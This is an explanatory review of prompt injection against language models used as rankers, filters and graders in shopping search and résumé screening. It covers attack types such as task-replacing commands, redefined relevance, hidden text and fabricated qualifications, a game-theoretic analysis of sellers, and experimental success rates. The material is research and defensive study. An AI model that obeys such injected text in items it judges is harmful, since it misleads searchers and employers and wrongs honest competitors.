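# Prompt injection against language models used as rankers, filters and graders

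## How language models rank, filter and grade content

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. Companies now use these models to judge items such as web pages, product listings, résumés, posts, advertisements and academic papers. A *ranker* puts items in order, a *filter* admits or blocks them, and a *grader* scores them. Most of these items have an author who benefits from a good result. *Prompt injection* is text placed in an item to make the model depart from the task its operator set.

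These models judge content at a large scale. Amazon reported that more than 250 million customers used its shopping assistant, Rufus, in 2025; the company renamed it Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, the company blocked or removed over 8.3 billion advertisements in 2025, partly with tools built on its Gemini models.

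### One listing in a shopping search

Suppose a seller writes the title and bullet points for a camping stove on a shopping site, and a shopper asks for a stove that works in wind. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline for this kind of request using Amazon product-search data. The pipeline's settings show what happens to the seller's text.

First, a *retriever* scores every listing in the catalogue against the query. It either counts shared words, giving more weight to rare ones, or turns the query and listing into lists of numbers and measures how close they are. This stage has no prompt, so the seller's text has no instructions to interfere with and affects the score only through its match with the query. The ten highest-scoring listings move to the next stage.

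A slower language model, the *reranker*, then reorders those ten listings. In its prompt, the operator first states that the model ranks passages by relevance, then supplies each listing as a numbered passage. In a closing message, the operator repeats the query and asks for only the passage numbers, in order. The stove's title and bullet points therefore appear in full between two sets of operator instructions.

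The top five listings then go into a second prompt, for the *generator*, which writes the answer. The operator tells the model to act as a shopping assistant, gives it the query and the list of products, and asks for the three best with a one-sentence justification of each. The seller's text can therefore influence both a product's place in the list and the reasons given to the shopper.

If the retriever ranks the stove eleventh, neither model receives its text. *E-GEO* (2025), a test bed for rewriting product listings to suit AI shopping engines, also notes that a product must be retrieved as a candidate before rewriting its listing can affect its rank.

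Commercial services use more than the seller's text. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists product descriptions, prices and other third-party content among ChatGPT's inputs, along with answers the model generates before it uses any new search results. Merchants can apply to send OpenAI their product data directly. Amazon has said its assistant draws on listing details, customer reviews, and community questions and answers. Reviewers, including a rival seller posing as a customer, can therefore also add text to the model's input. The research pipeline left out sales history and ratings, which are harder for a seller to forge. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may make attacks look stronger than they would be in a real shop.

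### Four ways to rank, and two other kinds of judge

The reranker above received ten listings and put them in order, which researchers call *listwise* ranking. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it alongside three alternatives, which differ in how many items share a prompt.

*Pointwise* ranking gives the model the query and one item per call. In one common version, the operator asks whether the item is relevant, reads the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and sorts the items by the resulting scores. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025) notes two drawbacks. The model never compares items, although a ranking is a set of comparisons, and the operator needs access to probabilities that vendors of closed models may withhold.

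*Pairwise* ranking gives the model two items and asks which is more relevant. Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for ten items and 780 for forty. *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) mentions sampling schemes and sorting algorithms that skip many of these comparisons. *Setwise* ranking asks the model to pick the best item from a small set (four items in the tests by Yin and colleagues) and repeats this with new sets until the items are ranked.

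Listwise ranking can order ten items in one call, but the prompt grows with every item, and models tend to make less use of the middle of a long prompt. *Hint-Augmented Re-ranking* (2025) splits each set of fifty retrieved products into five chunks of ten, takes the best two from each and merges the results. A listing of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) is then ranked against nine others in a prompt of roughly 3,300 tokens.

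A pointwise prompt contains text from one item's author. The other three methods put competing items in the same prompt, so text injected into one item can also affect how the model treats the others.

Filters usually work from a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that take a policy and a piece of content together and return a classification with reasoning. A product-review site, for example, could write a policy on fake reviews and have the model screen each submission. The model would then read the reviewer's text alongside the rules it is meant to apply to that text. Some filters also use evidence from outside the item. Google mentions account age, behavioural cues and campaign patterns, which an advertiser cannot change by rewording the advertisement.

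A recruiter's tool for scoring CVs is an everyday example of a grader. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a system whose operator instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements and then supplies each candidate's CV as data. In practice, the roles of ranker, filter and grader overlap. A grader also acts as a filter if its scores have a pass mark, and résumé screening can also involve ranking. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave their models ten résumés at once and asked for a strict order, which is listwise ranking.

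### Why an item can give orders

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits it into tokens. The operator's instructions and the item author's text become one sequence, and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. David C writes that current models therefore do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database code into a web form and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never runs the input as code. Language models have no separate channel for input, and David C thinks it quite possible that they will never have a complete fix of this kind.

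Chat systems mark which message comes from the operator, and developers train models to give that message priority. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, traces this training to a 2024 proposal by OpenAI researchers and calls the resulting order of priority "a preference, not a partition". The training makes a model less likely to follow a command in an item but does not rule it out. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to separate instructions from data within the model itself, by giving a token a different internal representation depending on which of the two it belongs to. This is a research design that standard models lack. Even a perfect separation would leave a judge open to influence, because its verdict has to depend on what the item contains.

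According to Rijo, the company Preamble privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison named it that September. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and five co-authors showed that an attacker can inject instructions without interacting with the application directly, by planting them in material that the model will fetch later. Researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection, and it includes injection through a listing or a résumé.

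### Commands, false data and hidden text

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines résumés from the hiring-software company hireEZ and distinguishes two forms of injection. *Instruction injection* gives the model a command, such as an order to approve the candidate. *Data injection* adds hidden content, such as skills or keywords, that contains no command but improves the verdict if the model counts it as part of the résumé.

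The design of hiring software can favour data injection over injected commands. Many systems parse a résumé into fields before scoring it, and *ResumeShield* (2026), a benchmark for résumé-screening attacks, cites this as the reason fabricated qualifications can work more reliably than commands. An invented skill goes into the skills field and reaches the grader, but there is no field for a command.

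One of the two texts that Baxi and colleagues tested praised the candidate without giving the model an order or adding a qualification. They call this *descriptive* injection, as opposed to *instructive* injection, which directs the model's decision. Descriptive injection is closer to data injection but doesn't fit neatly, because it adds opinion, while the résumés in the hireEZ study added skills and experience.

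Injected text may be visible or hidden. *Hidden text* is text that software extracts from an item but a human reader does not see. In a résumé, it may match the colour of the page, be too small to read, lie outside the page or sit in a layer that the viewing software does not display. Web pages can hide text in similar ways, such as in comments in the page's code. A model that receives only the extracted text gets the hidden words along with the visible ones.

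Concealment also helps distinguish manipulation from ordinary self-promotion, which can be hard to tell apart. A visible list of skills is normal in a résumé, though a false one is a lie, and a shop that rewords a listing so that a shopping assistant will favor it may be doing ordinary marketing. It is much harder to think of an honest reason for hiding qualifications from the employer while leaving them readable by the software. Still, hidden text alone is weak evidence of manipulation because formatting sometimes hides text by accident, and the detectors that Zhang and colleagues built have to allow for that.

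### What the attacker knows

Researchers test attackers with very different levels of access to the model. A *white-box* attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can calculate which tokens push the output towards the result the attacker wants. The resulting text often makes no sense to a human reader. A *black-box* attacker can only submit queries and read outputs, and improves the text by trial and error. A *no-box* attacker cannot interact with the system.

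Job applicants mostly belong in the last group. Zhang and colleagues assume that an applicant knows employers use automated screening but does not know the system's design, prompts or parsing rules, and cannot query it. A seller is better placed, since anyone can query a shopping assistant and see which products it returns. The feedback is noisy because OpenAI and Amazon both tailor results to each shopper. White-box access is plausible only when the operator uses a model with published weights and the attacker finds out which one. In the shopping pipeline described earlier, Yin and colleagues tested the best case for a white-box attacker by giving their attacks access to the exact model used as reranker and generator, the openly published Qwen3-8B.

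### Measuring success and harm

The *attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the injected item gets the verdict its author wanted. Researchers differ in how strictly they define success, so their percentages cannot be compared without checking the definitions.

| Study | What counts as a success |
|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, on rankers | The injected document comes first, having not been the model's choice before |
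| Yin and colleagues, on the shopping pipeline | The injected product is among the three recommended |
| Baxi and colleagues, on résumés | The injected résumé gains at least one place |

Moving a résumé from eighth to seventh out of ten counts as a success under the last definition, even though a candidate in either place is unlikely to get an interview.

Success rates measure the attacker's gain, so researchers use *nDCG@10* (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results) to measure the searcher's loss. Each result contributes its relevance grade divided by log2(rank + 1), so a relevant result counts for less the lower it ranks. Dividing the total by the highest total any ordering could reach gives a score between 0 and 1.

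Suppose a query has one relevant item, of grade 1. At rank 1 the item contributes 1/log2(2), which is 1, and no ordering can do better, so nDCG@10 is 1. If three irrelevant items carrying injected text are ranked above it, the relevant item drops to rank 4 and contributes 1/log2(5), so nDCG@10 falls to about 0.43. It would be about 0.29 if the item were at rank 10, and zero at rank 11.

A successful attack can harm the searcher's results much less than that. If ten equally relevant items fill the top ten and an injected irrelevant item takes first place, pushing the last of them out, the attack has fully succeeded, but nDCG@10 is still about 0.78. If the injected item overtakes only other irrelevant items, the score does not change. Yin and colleagues therefore report both success rate and nDCG@10 for rankers, and found that a high success rate does not always come with a severe drop in nDCG@10.

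When nobody attacked the shopping pipeline, listwise reranking raised nDCG@10 from 0.597, the score for word matching alone, to 0.624. If injection lowered the average score by more than 0.027, the operator would be better off with no reranker. Filters and graders don't produce a top ten, so studies of them count wrong admissions or measure changes in score instead.

### A wrong verdict and a hijacked agent

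Much of the concern about prompt injection involves *agents*, models that can use tools such as a mailbox or a payment account. An attacker who controls an agent can make it send private data or spend money. David C therefore advises builders to limit what the system can do with conventional software that does not depend on the model's judgement.

Limiting the actions a model can take does little to protect a ranker. A steered reranker still returns ten numbers in the required format and need not break any rule, but the numbers are in the wrong order. The person who asked may not notice. Rijo cites cases from StakeBench, a June 2026 test of web agents, in which the shopper still gets an acceptable recommendation but a competing seller loses out. Shopping assistants, however, are beginning to combine the problem of manipulated rankings with that of harmful actions. Amazon's assistant can buy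 a product by itself once the price falls to a level the customer has set, and it would do the same for a product the customer found through a steered recommendation.

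## Theory: why item text has influence and why authors compete to use it

There are two theoretical reasons to expect prompt injection to persist in rankers, filters and graders. A model can't judge an item unless the item's text can affect the verdict. And authors who compete for good verdicts can each gain by injecting, even when all of them would be better off if nobody did.

### A judge has to read the item

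Limiting what a model can do protects agents better than it protects judges. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. One of their examples is an assistant that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model with no tools reads each file and returns only yes or no, so a malicious file can't make the assistant send private documents to a stranger. The file can still cause that model to misclassify it as an invoice, but an attacker could get the same result by planting an actual invoice.

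This remaining weakness is minor for the email assistant but matters more for a filter, whose entire output is a yes or no. Reading each item separately at least stops text in one résumé from affecting the verdict on another.

An operator could go further and ignore the author's text altogether. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, point out that a fixed ranking is highly robust to changes in documents but can be a much worse guide to what the searcher wants.

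### Which additions should count

Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, define robustness for a grader that compares two answers. If the grader f sees a question x and answers a and b, and an attacker appends text t to b, a robust grader keeps its original judgment:

f(x, a, b + t) = f(x, a, b)

Requiring that added text not change a grader's verdict works in the intended case, where the text adds nothing to the answer. The requirement can't hold for every addition, because any item is a blank page plus added text. A grader that never responded to additions would give every item the verdict it gives a blank page.

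The condition therefore needs a rule about which additions to ignore. If a nurse applying for a hospital job adds a licence that she holds but forgot to list, the verdict should change. A clear, honest paragraph on why her experience suits the ward might reasonably change it too. If she writes that she "led" a team when she only sometimes covered for its leader, a careful employer would discount the claim, though it is hard to say by how much. A command to the model should not help her at all. Of these additions, only the command is recognisable from its wording. An invented licence reads like a real one, so the employer has to check the register.

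An attacker can influence a model without giving it a command. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) observe in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* that it is enough to persuade the model that a product is the best, while the model still follows the user's request.

Mathematics is a useful test of persuasion because rhetoric has no bearing on whether a solution is correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models wrong solutions to mark from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive language such as flattery or an appeal to authority. All 14 were susceptible. In a closer comparison of four models on six sets of problems, appeals to reciprocity raised the average mark in 23 of 24 cases, while appeals to pity did so in only 7. The effects were small. Appeals to consistency had the largest effect, raising marks by 3.55% on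 average where they worked, or roughly 0.13 points on a mark of 3.6. A difference of that size could matter near a pass mark or in a close ranking, but rarely elsewhere. Warning the models about persuasion reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The line between legitimate and illegitimate edits is harder to draw outside mathematics. Kurland and Tennenholtz report two tests for a legitimate edit made to gain rank: the new document must stay faithful to the old one, and its quality must not fall. A hidden command could pass both if a person judged the page as displayed. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses a different standard, under which the correct verdict is the one the author's original input deserved. This works well against a job applicant's invented skills but, taken literally, also gives no credit to someone who earns a real licence in order to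 get the job.

An operator can probably prevent most manipulation by ignoring commands and hidden text, which have little honest use in an item, and by checking important facts against records the author doesn't control. Authors could still exaggerate and persuade skilfully, as they can with human judges.

### The two-seller game

Suppose two sellers offer equivalent products through the same shopping assistant, and each decides whether to inject. The numbers below are illustrative profits for one round, such as a month.

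| | B refrains | B injects |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 75 |
| A injects | A 75, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

If B refrains, A earns 75 by injecting and 50 by refraining. If B injects, A earns 40 by injecting and 20 by refraining. A does better by injecting in both cases, and so does B. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both inject and earn 40 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had refrained.

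Repetition can change the outcome, because a seller who injects today may face retaliation tomorrow. Suppose each seller refrains until the other injects, and then injects forever. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Permanent restraint is worth 50/(1 − δ). Injecting now and living with the retaliation is worth 75 + 40δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

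δ ≥ (75 − 50)/(75 − 40) ≈ 0.71

An established company that plans years ahead would easily meet that threshold if rounds lasted a month. But restraint is only one possible outcome. If each seller expects the other to inject in every round, injecting is still the best response for both, however patient they are.

### When retaliation fails to deter

*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models a general version of this game. Two identical sellers split a market of fixed size, and their products are perfect substitutes. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, the sellers split a market worth a fraction β of its normal value, because the search results have become worse. At the end of every round, each seller sees what the other did.

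The payoffs in the table fit this model if the market is worth 100, an attack costs 5 and succeeds 60% of the time, and β is about 0.72. A lone attacker then expects 60 from success, plus 20 from an even split after failure, minus the cost of 5, which makes 75. With costs measured as a share of the market, Hu's threshold for restraint is

δ ≥ (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²)

Less severe punishment makes restraint harder to sustain. If the rival retaliates once and then forgives, the threshold in the example rises from 0.71 to 0.83. It also rises to 0.83 if the seller pays for the attack only once, which seems realistic for text that stays on a page.

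Cheap attacks are difficult to deter even when they seldom work. If an attack is free, the immediate gain is proportional to its success rate p, while the loss from lasting mutual attack is proportional to p², so halving the success rate halves the gain but cuts the loss to a quarter. Restraint requires a discount factor of about 0.86 when a free attack succeeds 60% of the time, and 0.97 when it succeeds 10% of the time. But if every attempt costs 5, an attack that works less than 10% of the time loses money and needs no deterrent.

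Hu also finds "futile defense" regions, where capping the success rate doesn't reduce an attacker's maximum gain. In the example, with a discount factor of 0.70, breaking restraint is most profitable at a success rate of about 77%. Capping success at 80% would therefore make no difference, and only a cap below about 49% would restore restraint. This result depends on both sellers having the same success rate, so that a weaker attack also brings weaker retaliation. If the rival's success rate and the cost of attacking stayed fixed, lowering the attacker's success rate would always reduce its profit. The finding therefore supports raising the cost of attacks as well as blocking them, but it doesn't justify giving up on partial defences.

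When sellers differ, restraint lasts only if the seller most tempted to attack holds back. That may be the seller whose attack is cheapest or most effective, or the one who cares least about the future. The threshold also depends on the number of sellers. If ten share the same market, restraint earns each 10, a lone injector expects 59, and the threshold is about 0.91. Hu reports that restraint becomes easier as the number of simultaneous attackers grows, but the formula behind this counts every attacker as a winner whenever any of them wins. Applied to two sellers, it doubles the payoff that the original model gives for one-sided success.

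The available data do not show how real markets compare with these thresholds. Hu estimates that an attack costs between 0.015% and 45% of a round's gross profit from the relevant searches, a range so wide that the cost could deter almost nobody or nearly everyone.

### Older models of gaming a judge

Hu's search engine never responds to the sellers, but earlier researchers did model a judge that responds. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models a contest between a spam filter and a spammer. Each change to an email carries a penalty for the spammer, who makes changes only when getting through is worth more than the penalty. The paper tested a filter that adds up the evidence from individual words. Of 481 spam emails in one collection, it missed 94 when the spammer changed nothing and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words to each email. A second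 filter, which calculated how the spammer would have altered each message, missed 93 and blocked no legitimate email.

That recovery depended on the filter knowing the spammer's costs and method, and on the spammer knowing the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge, and instead study how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to attack it. Even with good information, the two sides may not settle into stable strategies. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, words that had looked innocent became signs of spam, the spammer dropped them, and they began to look innocent again. The filter's performance swung between two levels.

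Hardt and colleagues meant their model to cover more than spammers. In it, a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting people, and a "Contestant" then changes his input if acceptance is worth more to him than the change costs. In their example, a school admits children from homes with many books because the number of books predicts success. Parents can then buy books nobody reads. If the school wants families who began with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 50, it can require 150. Families who began with fewer than 100 would have to spend more than the place is worth.

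Raising the bar works here because faking takes more effort for those who start further from it. This isn't true of injected text, since adding a sentence to a bad résumé takes about as much effort as adding one to a good résumé. If every possible edit takes less effort than acceptance is worth, the model implies that a published filter that accepts any text at all will end up accepting everyone. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to get close to the best possible filter for some kinds of cost function, but even the best possible filter may be poor when editing is nearly effortless. This is a strong argument for including evidence that is hard to fake, such as a long sales history.

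Kurland and Tennenholtz's *Competitive search* adds competition among many authors and shows that honest editing can also do damage. Suppose a page is the only source on a rare topic but also covers a common one, for which it ranks poorly. Its author may delete the rare material to make the page more focused, and searchers then lose that source. Ranking purely by relevance encourages this. In one model, results were better over time when the ranker sometimes swapped similarly relevant pages to favour the more varied one.

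Authors who can't see the ranking rule also learn from the documents that rank highest. According to *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), copying earlier top-ranked documents is an equilibrium strategy under this uncertainty, and *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes the same behaviour in contests among people and automated writers. A successful injection on a public page could spread this way once rivals inspected the page's code. But competitive-search research has mostly set spam aside, and *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) still considers only edits that don't degrade a document.

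### Detection, reputation and unknown rivals

None of these models combines many competing authors with an operator who looks for injection and punishes it. Even a modest chance of detection could change the result. If an operator permanently banned a seller who earns 50 a round and has a discount factor of 0.9, the seller would lose future profits worth 450 today. A one-round gain of 25 therefore isn't worth a risk of detection above about 6%, even if no rival retaliates. An honest seller banned by mistake would lose the same 450, so an operator should be careful about acting on weak evidence.

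Reputation appears in Hu's model only as a higher discount factor. In practice, reputation matters less when a banned seller can easily open a new account under another name, because the seller then has little reputation to lose.

Retaliation also requires authors to know who their rivals are and what they have done. Hu treats perfect observation as the most favourable case for restraint, but sellers usually see only rankings and traffic. Kurland and Tennenholtz suggest that future research model authors who have to guess what others will write. The repeated game fits job applicants even less well, because they don't see each other's résumés, may never compete again and can't retaliate. They face something close to the one-round game, in which injecting is the better choice whatever the others do. Only the fear of being caught, or a belief that injecting is wrong, holds them back. If many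 of them inject, their gains may partly cancel out, which researchers have tested on résumé screeners.

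## Experiments on search rankers

The main experiments on rankers use public collections of search queries for which people have already graded many passages for relevance. Researchers pick a passage the model did not prefer, add text to it and run the ranking again. *The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two families of instruction injection this way.

The first family of attacks tells the model to stop judging relevance and do a simpler task, to which the injected passage is the only answer. The second keeps the task but redefines relevance so that the injected passage fits best. Qian and colleagues consider the second the more practical threat because, unlike the first, it doesn't require the attacker to know what form of answer the operator expects, such as a single letter.

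Qian and colleagues tested eight models on queries from the 2019 and 2020 Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation of search systems. The models ranked two passages at a time in pairwise trials and four in setwise and listwise trials. On the 2019 queries, injected text that redefined relevance worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini in at least 99.8% of trials under all three methods. On Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, it worked in 27% of pairwise, 62% of setwise and 29% of listwise trials. The researchers concluded that more capable models are easier to steer. They attribute this to these models following instructions well but struggling to tell the operator's instructions from text in a passage.

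One of their own tests gave the opposite result. For ten queries, they took the top ten pages from Google, had a model rank them, and injected text into the page it ranked last. Llama-3-8B moved that page up by 2.1 to 4.7 places on average, depending on how they worded the ranking prompt. The larger Llama-3-70B moved it up by only 0.8 to 2.3 places. This is weak evidence, because they used only ten queries and the results varied a lot between them, but it was their only test on whole web pages.

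### The replication

Yin and colleagues repeated these experiments and extended them to more models. They ran 4,096 trials for each combination of model, ranking method, attack and query set. They tested models with published weights, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1-mini, whose size OpenAI has not published.

The pairwise and setwise results were close to the originals, differing by less than six percentage points on average. The listwise results differed more, mainly because the original prompt for replacing the task contained an error that led models to give invalid answers. Yin and colleagues corrected the prompt after contacting the original team. It then no longer matched the prompt used for the other two methods, so they left the listwise results for this attack out of most later comparisons.

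Both teams excluded invalid answers when calculating success rates, so the percentages are higher than they would be as a share of all trials. With the corrected prompt, Llama-3.3-70B put the injected passage first in 1,595 listwise answers, which is 55% of the 2,919 valid answers but 39% of all 4,096 trials.

The table gives the replication's success rates on the 2019 queries when the injected text was at the end of the passage. Rates are rounded to whole percentages.

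| Model | Pairwise, task replaced | Pairwise, relevance redefined | Setwise, task replaced | Setwise, relevance redefined | Listwise, relevance redefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100 | 75 | 76 | 37 | 2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 3 | 73 | 71 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 8 | 87 | 84 | 38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90 | 98 | 89 | 97 | 97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96 | 95 | 90 | 96 | 97 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 16 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 17 |
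| Gemma-3-4B | 61 | 38 | 56 | 39 | 30 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 92 | 94 | 89 | 92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99 | 71 | 95 | 91 | 99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

Llama-3.3-70B chose the injected passage in all 4,096 pairwise trials where the injection replaced the task, and in more than 99.7% of valid answers in each of the other four columns.

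### Model size

Larger models were generally easier to steer, but not consistently. In pairwise ranking, injected text that redefined relevance succeeded 75% of the time against the smallest Qwen3 model, and 3%, 8%, 98% and 95% of the time against successively larger ones. When the injected text replaced the task, the smallest of the five Qwen3 models was the most vulnerable. Yin and colleagues describe the increase in vulnerability with size in the Gemma-3 family as largely steady, but the pairwise success rate for redefining relevance fell from 92% at 12 billion parameters to 71% at 27 billion. Qian and colleagues had found nearly the same drop, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

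Some small models may resist because they can't carry out the injected command. Qwen3-1.7B almost always followed injected text that replaced the task, but it rarely applied a new definition of relevance when comparing two passages. Gemma-3-1B resisted nearly every attack, but it ranked poorly even without one, with an nDCG@10 of 0.23 compared with 0.51 for simple word matching. A low attack success rate is therefore evidence of robustness only if the model also ranks well.

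The largest models in the table are the most useful rankers, but injection succeeded at least 70% of the time in every column against every model with 12 billion parameters or more. An operator who switches from a small model to a larger one of the same generation for better rankings can expect injection to work at least as well. Yin and colleagues also tested a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Injection had an average success rate of 85% against this model, compared with 84% against a conventional model of similar total size.

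### Position and length

The attack's success sometimes depended on where the text sat in a passage, although Qian and colleagues described it as independent of position. In their pairwise ranking trials, redefining relevance worked on Qwen3-32B 95% of the time with the text at the end and 59% with it at the beginning. The replication found nearly the same gap.

For most other models, position made little difference in pairwise ranking. It mattered more in setwise ranking, where injected text at the end often had a success rate 10 to 20 points higher, depending on the model family and the attack. Yin and colleagues suggest that surrounding text interferes less with an injected command when there are only two passages.

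Longer documents may offer some protection against injection. Yin and colleagues ran the same attacks on four specialised collections and found the highest success rates on DBpedia, whose entries average 50 words. Rates were lower on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments averaging 292 words, than on medical abstracts averaging 161 words. Yin and colleagues suggest that a long document dilutes the injected text. However, rates were lower still on SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts averaging 214 words. The collections also differ in subject and in how finely people graded relevance, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. A direct test would put the same injected text into short and long versions of the same document.

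Dilution could also explain the smaller movements in the test on whole web pages. If dilution is real, results on short passages overstate the risk for a search engine that gives its reranker full pages, but not for a shop whose listings are a few dozen words long.

### Damage to a full ranking

To measure the harm to searchers, Yin and colleagues ran a two-stage search. They used word matching to pick 100 passages for each query, then had the model rerank them setwise. In the attacked version, they injected text into every passage that human graders had marked irrelevant and left the relevant ones unchanged.

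Llama-3.3-70B's nDCG@10 fell from 0.73 to 0.07 in the worst of the four conditions, when the injected text replaced the task and came at the end of each passage. In the mildest condition, it fell to 0.30. Word matching alone scored 0.51, so the operator would have done better without the model in all four conditions. For 14 of the 15 models in this test, injected text did significantly more damage at the end of passages than at the beginning.

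Larger models usually lost more. This is partly because they started with higher scores, but the proportional loss also tended to increase with size. Averaged over the four conditions, Qwen3-0.6B lost 55% of its score, Qwen3-14B lost 74% and Llama-3.3-70B lost 80%. Qwen3-32B was again an exception, losing 66%.

These figures come from an extreme case in which every irrelevant author injects and no relevant author does. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would need to know which candidates were irrelevant and be able to alter them all, which is unlikely in practice. The test therefore shows close to the worst outcome for the searcher. It doesn't show what a single cheating author would gain, because if dozens inject at once, most of them still can't reach the top.

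The pairwise and setwise trials are more informative about the effect of a single injected passage, because they altered only one passage at a time. Their results can be roughly extended to a full search. Sorting 100 passages in groups of four arranges them in a tree with five levels, so a passage at the bottom has to win four comparisons to reach the top. If it wins each one 99.8% of the time, as injected passages did with Llama-3.3-70B, it reaches the top in about 99% of searches. At 90% per comparison, it does so in about 66%. These estimates assume that the comparisons are independent and that win rates from sampled sets also hold against the strongest candidates, which nobody tested here.

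The passage also has to reach the reranker. In the ranking test, Yin and colleagues altered passages that had already been retrieved. But in their later study of a whole shopping pipeline, only about 59% of listings with a command of this kind survived retrieval.

### Encoder-decoder models

All the models in the table are *decoder-only* models, which process a prompt from left to right. An *encoder-decoder* model processes the whole prompt before writing its answer, letting each token draw on the tokens both before and after it. Yin and colleagues tested two such models from Google's Flan-T5 family, with 0.8 billion and 3 billion parameters. The injected passage won only about 3% of pairwise and setwise trials with either model. In the full search, both models' nDCG@10 barely changed, even with every irrelevant passage altered.

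Unlike Gemma-3-1B, these models ranked well. Without an attack, the larger one scored 0.69, the same as Llama-3.1-8B. In listwise ranking, however, both of these models failed to produce valid answers with or without injected text, so their 0% attack success rates there don't measure resistance.

Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions makes the model less likely to favour commands near the end of a prompt. They also suggest that Flan-T5's early training, which involved filling in missing stretches of text, may help it detect material that doesn't belong. They didn't test either explanation, and Flan-T5 differs from Qwen3 and Gemma-3 in its training data as well as its design. Evidence from outside ranking suggests that the design alone isn't enough to prevent attacks. *Vocabulary Attack to Hijack Large Language Model Applications* (2024) reports more successful attacks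 on a Flan model than on the chat version of Llama 2, and attributes the difference mostly to Llama's chat training.

An earlier ranking experiment also seems to conflict with the Flan-T5 result. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, tested monoT5, an encoder-decoder model trained specifically to score relevance. It scores each passage separately, by the probability it gives to "true" as the next word. The researchers added words from the model's own prompt to passages, but no commands. In the most effective variant, 78% of passages rose in the ranking by monoT5's base version, with an average gain of 64 places in a list of 1,000.

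The prompt words themselves may not have caused this. Parry and colleagues also tried control words that don't appear in the prompt. On the smallest version of monoT5, one of these raised passages by 112 places on average, while the best prompt word raised them by 13. The model may respond unpredictably to odd additions. Model size had no consistent effect. The word that worked best on the base version did almost nothing on the version with 3 billion parameters, but a different word raised passages there by more than 40 places.

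Different measures of success help explain the difference between the two sets of results. Parry and colleagues counted a rise of a single place as a success, while Yin and colleagues required the injected passage to beat every other passage in the prompt. MonoT5 also produces a continuous score, so a slight change in probability can move a passage past many others with similar scores, whereas an injection against Flan-T5 had to change the model's choice. Most of the large movements in monoT5's rankings were well down the list, where few searchers look, and passages already near the top moved much less.

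The effect on search quality was small in both studies. When Parry and colleagues applied the strongest variant to every irrelevant passage, monoT5's nDCG@10 on the 2019 queries fell from 0.70 to 0.67. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell by 0.65 in a comparable worst case.

The studies also used different attacks, with commands tested on Flan-T5 and added words on monoT5. Flan-T5 may ignore commands but still respond to added words, and monoT5, which was trained only to score relevance, may have little tendency to follow commands at all. Neither team tried the other's attack on its own model, so both possibilities remain untested in these studies. The Flan-T5 result is good evidence that the model resists two families of commands, but not that encoder-decoder rankers are safe from manipulation in general.

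### Added text without commands

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, give a stronger reason for caution about such rankers. They inserted search queries into randomly chosen, unrelated passages, then reranked each altered passage with the top 100 results from a word-matching search. With one copy of the query at the start, the base version of monoT5 ranked the passage in its top five 27% of the time. With three copies, it did so 61% of the time and ranked the passage first 29% of the time. Adding only the important words from the query had a smaller but still substantial effect.

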